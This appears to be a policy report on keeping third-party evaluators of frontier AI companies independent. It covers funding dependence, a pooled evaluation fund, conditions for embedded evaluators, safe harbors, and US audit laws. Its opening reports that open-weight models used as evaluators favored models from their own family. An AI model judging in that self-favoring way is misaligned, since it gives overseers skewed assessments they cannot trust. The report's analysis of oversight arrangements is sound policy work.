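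Running a model locally doesn't remove its bias. All four open-weight families that Awuni and colleagues tested favored models from their own family, and DeepSeek's models favored DeepSeek. Even when working offline, an overseer examining OpenAI would do better to use another company's open-weight model than one of OpenAI's.

Embedded evaluators have less choice about which AI to use. Anthropic would presumably not let METR send confidential training data to OpenAI for a second opinion. METR could instead ask to run another company's open-weight model inside Anthropic, which would check Claude's analysis without the data leaving the company. METR would still need Anthropic's permission to install the model.

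## Arrangements that reduce dependence

An evaluator risks less by publishing a critical finding if the company is less likely to withdraw its support (p), supplies a smaller share of what the evaluator needs (s), or supplies something the evaluator can replace (r). The hypothetical evaluator described earlier had a 20% chance of losing one company's support, which gave it an expected loss of $80,000. Halving that chance would cut the expected loss to $40,000, as would halving the company's share or raising the replaceable part from one-third to two-thirds.

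These changes are interchangeable in the model, but different people have to make them. An evaluator can look for more donors on its own, but it can't stop a company from ending a contract, so lowering p usually takes a binding agreement, a law or a fund that the company doesn't control.

### More suppliers and money paid in advance

An evaluator can depend less on any one AI company by getting a smaller share of its income from each. If four companies each supply 15% of its income, none of them can threaten it as much as a single company that supplies 60%. But the industry still supplies 60%, and a report that strengthened the case for regulation could annoy all four at once.

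Public money can reduce the share of an evaluator's funding that comes from industry. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is funded by both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry. Its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other. Kalkar and colleagues suggest the institute as one model for AI evaluation. An evaluator funded this way would still be short of money if either sponsor pulled out.

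Paying an overseer in advance protects it, but the protection weakens as the money runs down. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, began with $130 million in an irrevocable trust, meant to last six years. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, and ending a board member's contract requires the trustees' agreement. But the board relies on Meta to top up the trust. If it spends evenly, it will have only one year of funding left after the fifth year, when offending Meta is much riskier than at the start.

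An evaluator can buy tools and computing power elsewhere, but only the company can provide access to its unreleased model. A legal right to that access would take away the company's discretion to refuse, as Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does for platform data.

### How a pooled fund works

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator or influencing the result. Their plan would work as follows:

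1. A law makes the companies pay a fee in advance. The fee depends on how much work each company creates, including how many families of models it has and how hard they are to assess.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. A publicly accountable body approves its budget and fees, and an independent auditor checks its accounts every year.
3. A separate body decides which evaluators qualify for which kinds of work. An evaluator that is good at testing classroom tutors wouldn't automatically qualify to test hacking skills.
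4. Qualified evaluators bid for an assessment by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need. The fund rejects inadequate plans before comparing prices, and an allocation committee oversees the choice. The company can object that an evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
5. The fund pays the evaluator at agreed milestones, such as when it finishes collecting data and when it submits the report. The evaluator earns the same whether the model passes or fails, and gets no bonus for finding more problems. The administrator doesn't need to see the findings at all.

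A company could still try to limit what the evaluator sees. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let an evaluator report that it had insufficient evidence, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding records. An arbitration authority would settle disputes over what the company has to share.

Parts of this plan have precedents. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their products. Public companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of their auditors. Because these companies still choose and pay their own auditors, the PCAOB is a precedent for the levy but not for assigning evaluators. The best evidence for assignment comes from the experiment in Gujarat, though it tested several changes at once.

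### A $60 million example

Suppose four AI companies pay $24 million, $18 million, $12 million and $6 million into a fund. The administrator divides the $60 million among the five accounts that Kalkar and colleagues recommend:

| Account | Amount | What it pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessments | $36 million | Twelve assessments at $3 million each |
| Protected reserve | $9 million | Repeat assessments and work after incidents |
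| Methods and new evaluators | $6 million | Training, shared tests and grants |
| Public reporting | $3 million | Summaries of results across companies |
| Administration | $6 million | Security, audits, appeals and assigning work |

Each company gets three assessments a year. Six evaluators carry out two each, so each earns $6 million.

Before the fund existed, one of these evaluators had the same $6 million budget but got half of it from the largest company. It couldn't replace that money, and a critical report raised the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points, an expected loss of $600,000.

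The company now has to pay its $24 million whatever the evaluator writes. If the company's complaints have no effect on who gets work, the evaluator can publish without risking any income. But the fund supplies the evaluator's whole budget. If complaints make the fund 10 percentage points more likely to drop the evaluator, the expected loss is again $600,000. This evaluator is therefore better off only if the fund is less than half as likely to punish a critical report as the company was.

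The reserve instead raises the probability that a suppressed finding comes out (q in the model). It could fund repeats of three of the twelve assessments, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. If the administrator chose the three at random, an evaluator that omitted a finding would face a one-in-four chance of someone else redoing its assessment.

### Who controls the fund

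Kalkar and colleagues would keep both companies and evaluators out of the fund's governance. Members of the allocation committee would serve fixed terms, disclose any conflict of interest and step aside where they had one. The committee would also be "independently selected", which leaves open who would select it.

If politicians appoint the committee's members, a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country could choose people the companies like. Experts could choose the members instead, but there aren't many experts and they tend to know each other. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from other researchers that evaluators and company staff often share social networks and ideas about AI risk, which could produce a "monoculture". A committee from the same circles might sincerely think an unusual evaluator's methods were poor and never give it any work, which would be a selection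 effect even if no company had any say.

Lawmakers could reduce this risk by dividing the appointments among several institutions and making the committee publish its reasons for each award. They would have to build most of the system first, since many of the bodies in the plan don't exist yet.

### Terms for evaluators inside a company

A fund can pay an evaluator, but the evaluator still has to get into the company and publish what it finds there. On September 18, 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and people from METR and Transluce, want all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators under these conditions:

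- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on the findings.
- **Publication.** Evaluators can release their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process. The company can ask for redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
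- **Retaliation.** Evaluators have reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and a source of funding that they can count on even after an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators can use the same relevant systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do similar risk assessments. They can also talk to staff candidly and one-on-one.

The signatories also want each company to embed several organizations and let them explain publicly where they disagree.

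The publication rule would be a big improvement on some current agreements, such as the one that stops Transluce from publishing results about models OpenAI uses only internally. But it might not have improved METR's report on Anthropic's research much, because Anthropic could presumably have called the evidence it removed critical intellectual property. The time limit applies to the process of asking for redactions, so a company that asked promptly could keep the evidence secret indefinitely. An outside referee for disputed redactions would help more than a longer list of principles.

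*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that companies grant any additional request for access unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluator the reason. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and the company would have to say which recommendations it planned to adopt.

An open letter can't force a company to accept these conditions. The signatories want someone to standardize and enforce them, and they cite the AEF-1 standard as one example of written terms. The AI Evaluator Forum lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all evaluators, as early adopters. A shared standard can give an evaluator more bargaining power, because a company that rejects its terms will be offered the same terms by the next evaluator. That advantage disappears if the company can find a competent evaluator that accepts less.

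### Safe harbors for researchers

Outside researchers need protection from bans and lawsuits too. A safe harbor provides it as long as they follow set rules.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lawmakers and AI companies create safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing. A company could promise in its terms not to ban or sue researchers who follow the rules, but it could change those terms later, whereas a law would be harder to reverse.

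The protection would apply only to people who followed established best practices. For example, a researcher who got a model to explain how to make a toxin might have to report the problem privately and leave the recipe out of the published paper. The proposal also aims to avoid a "liability gap", in which careless work hurts somebody and nobody has to pay for it.

A safe harbor for good-faith research gives a company's critics little protection if the company decides who acted in good faith. Detailed rules would make the decision more predictable, but a university with lawyers could follow them more easily than an individual such as Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned. A safe harbor also helps only people who already have access, since it doesn't require a company to share an unreleased model.

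### What American laws require

Several American measures deal with who may evaluate AI companies. They often use the term independent verification organization (IVO) for an evaluator that a public body has licensed or approved.

| Measure | Status | Must companies hire an evaluator? | Government's role in choosing one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 for large developers | None, beyond setting qualifications |
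| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | No | A state agency designates IVOs |
| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted in May 2026 | No | A state department can approve up to five IVOs |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Yes, for large developers | A federal official would license IVOs for the very largest |

Illinois went beyond the AI safety laws in California and New York by requiring an independent audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. An auditor must check whether the developer published a plan for managing catastrophic risks, followed it and met the act's reporting rules. The auditor can see the unredacted documents it reasonably needs. Neither the auditor nor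 the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, which leaves p well above zero. The audit rules don't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether free tokens would disqualify an evaluator such as METR. The developer also publishes the report, with redactions, and the act entitles state officials only to a redacted copy.

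California's law leaves audits by independent verification organizations (IVOs) optional. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO can charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, and must report relevant changes in its funding every year. Companies have a modest reason to hire one, because if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed an identified standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company that hires an IVO for this purpose presumably wants a favorable audit.

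Connecticut established its pilot of independent verification organizations (IVOs) through *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). According to the General Assembly's official analysis (2026), the consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs, and a research institute must evaluate the program and make recommendations. Kalkar and colleagues note that companies that pass can use the verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. With so few IVOs, the pilot may show whether verification is practical, but it will probably provide little evidence about whether approved evaluators become lenient.

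The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is stricter. It would require large developers to undergo yearly compliance audits on terms similar to those in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment.

The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't read a damaging report first and bargain over what officials would see. The company would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix the problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge whether the plan was good enough. Officials could demand the unredacted report. A Commerce Department official could review redactions that looked too broad and order an extra assessment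 to check an earlier finding.

The company would still choose its IVO from the licensed ones. The bill makes IVOs immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. An IVO that carelessly approved a dangerous model could still lose its license. The immunity mainly protects IVOs from lawsuits by victims. An AI company could probably still sue an IVO for allegedly leaking trade secrets, which is the more likely form of retaliation.

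The House referred the bill to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed its status as introduced.

### Security and cost

Evaluators with deeper access can leak more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that evaluators working inside a company may accidentally see sensitive information, and suggests vetting and supervising them and limiting what they take away. Some of these precautions weaken the evaluation. An engineer won't speak freely to an evaluator if a supervisor is listening. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking, which would make it hard to check complicated monitoring logs. The FRONTIER Act handles this better for the largest developers, since it requires their security rules to be "narrowly tailored".

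Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that approves evaluators, or a contractor it trusts, do the security checks. This would stop a company from using the checks to exclude people it dislikes.

The cost looks manageable for the biggest companies. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI development over three years spends about $3.3 billion a year, so the $24 million fee in the example would add about 0.7%. The burden is heavier for a developer at the bill's lower threshold of $1 billion over three years, where the $6 million fee would add 1.8%. Employees would also have to spend time answering questions and finding records. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics had already objected to the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier federal draft.

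### Too few auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law, but *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the law relies on a profession that doesn't exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues also say there are few qualified evaluators.

Rules that protect independence make the shortage of qualified auditors worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to step aside if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company being evaluated. Each rule is sensible, but together they exclude many of the people who understand these systems best. At first, lawmakers may have to accept some auditors with old ties to the industry, provided the auditors disclose those ties.

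A shortage of auditors could also make them more independent. If every large developer needs an audit and only a few firms can do one, an auditor that loses a client can soon find another, which raises r. This advantage would disappear if general consulting firms with little AI expertise could also do the audits. Setting high standards for auditors therefore protects their independence as well as the quality of their work.

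### Depending on the government instead

A government license frees an evaluator from having to please one company, but may make it dependent on the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official appointed by the commerce secretary would issue and revoke IVO licenses. An IVO that lost its license would lose all the work that requires one, so even a small chance of political retaliation could matter a great deal.

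The bill lists grounds for revoking a license and provides for expert panels to advise on the decision. It also requires a yearly report on IVOs' independence from the AI industry, but not from the administration. Kalkar and colleagues think it may be wise to shield the approving body from political pressure, and note that it need not be part of the government. For example, ABET, a nonprofit, accredits American engineering degrees.

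Involving several governments would also help, since an evaluator that lost favor in Washington could still work in Illinois. The federal bill would remove much of this protection. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk, and names the Illinois law as a target. If the Commerce Department then licensed only lenient evaluators, no state could require a tougher audit.

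### Audits that become routine

A mandatory audit can become what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a "checkbox exercise", in which auditors confirm that documents exist without finding out whether the safeguards work.

The Illinois law is vulnerable to this because it checks a company largely against the company's own plan, so a developer could pass by following a weak plan. The FRONTIER Act would have IVOs judge the plan too, but its standard is loose because it accepts precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator that wanted to please a client could argue that they do for almost any useful model.

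*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke the accreditation of firms that do poor work. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the approving body examine a mix of random, high-stakes and suspicious cases. It would send unsupported conclusions back for more testing at the evaluator's expense, which would give even an unmotivated evaluator a reason to be careful.

Annual audits can also go out of date quickly. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, so a company might release six between audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that an auditor state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse once those assumptions no longer hold. Under this rule, a company that replaced its monitoring system in March could no longer cite a January audit as evidence that its monitoring works.
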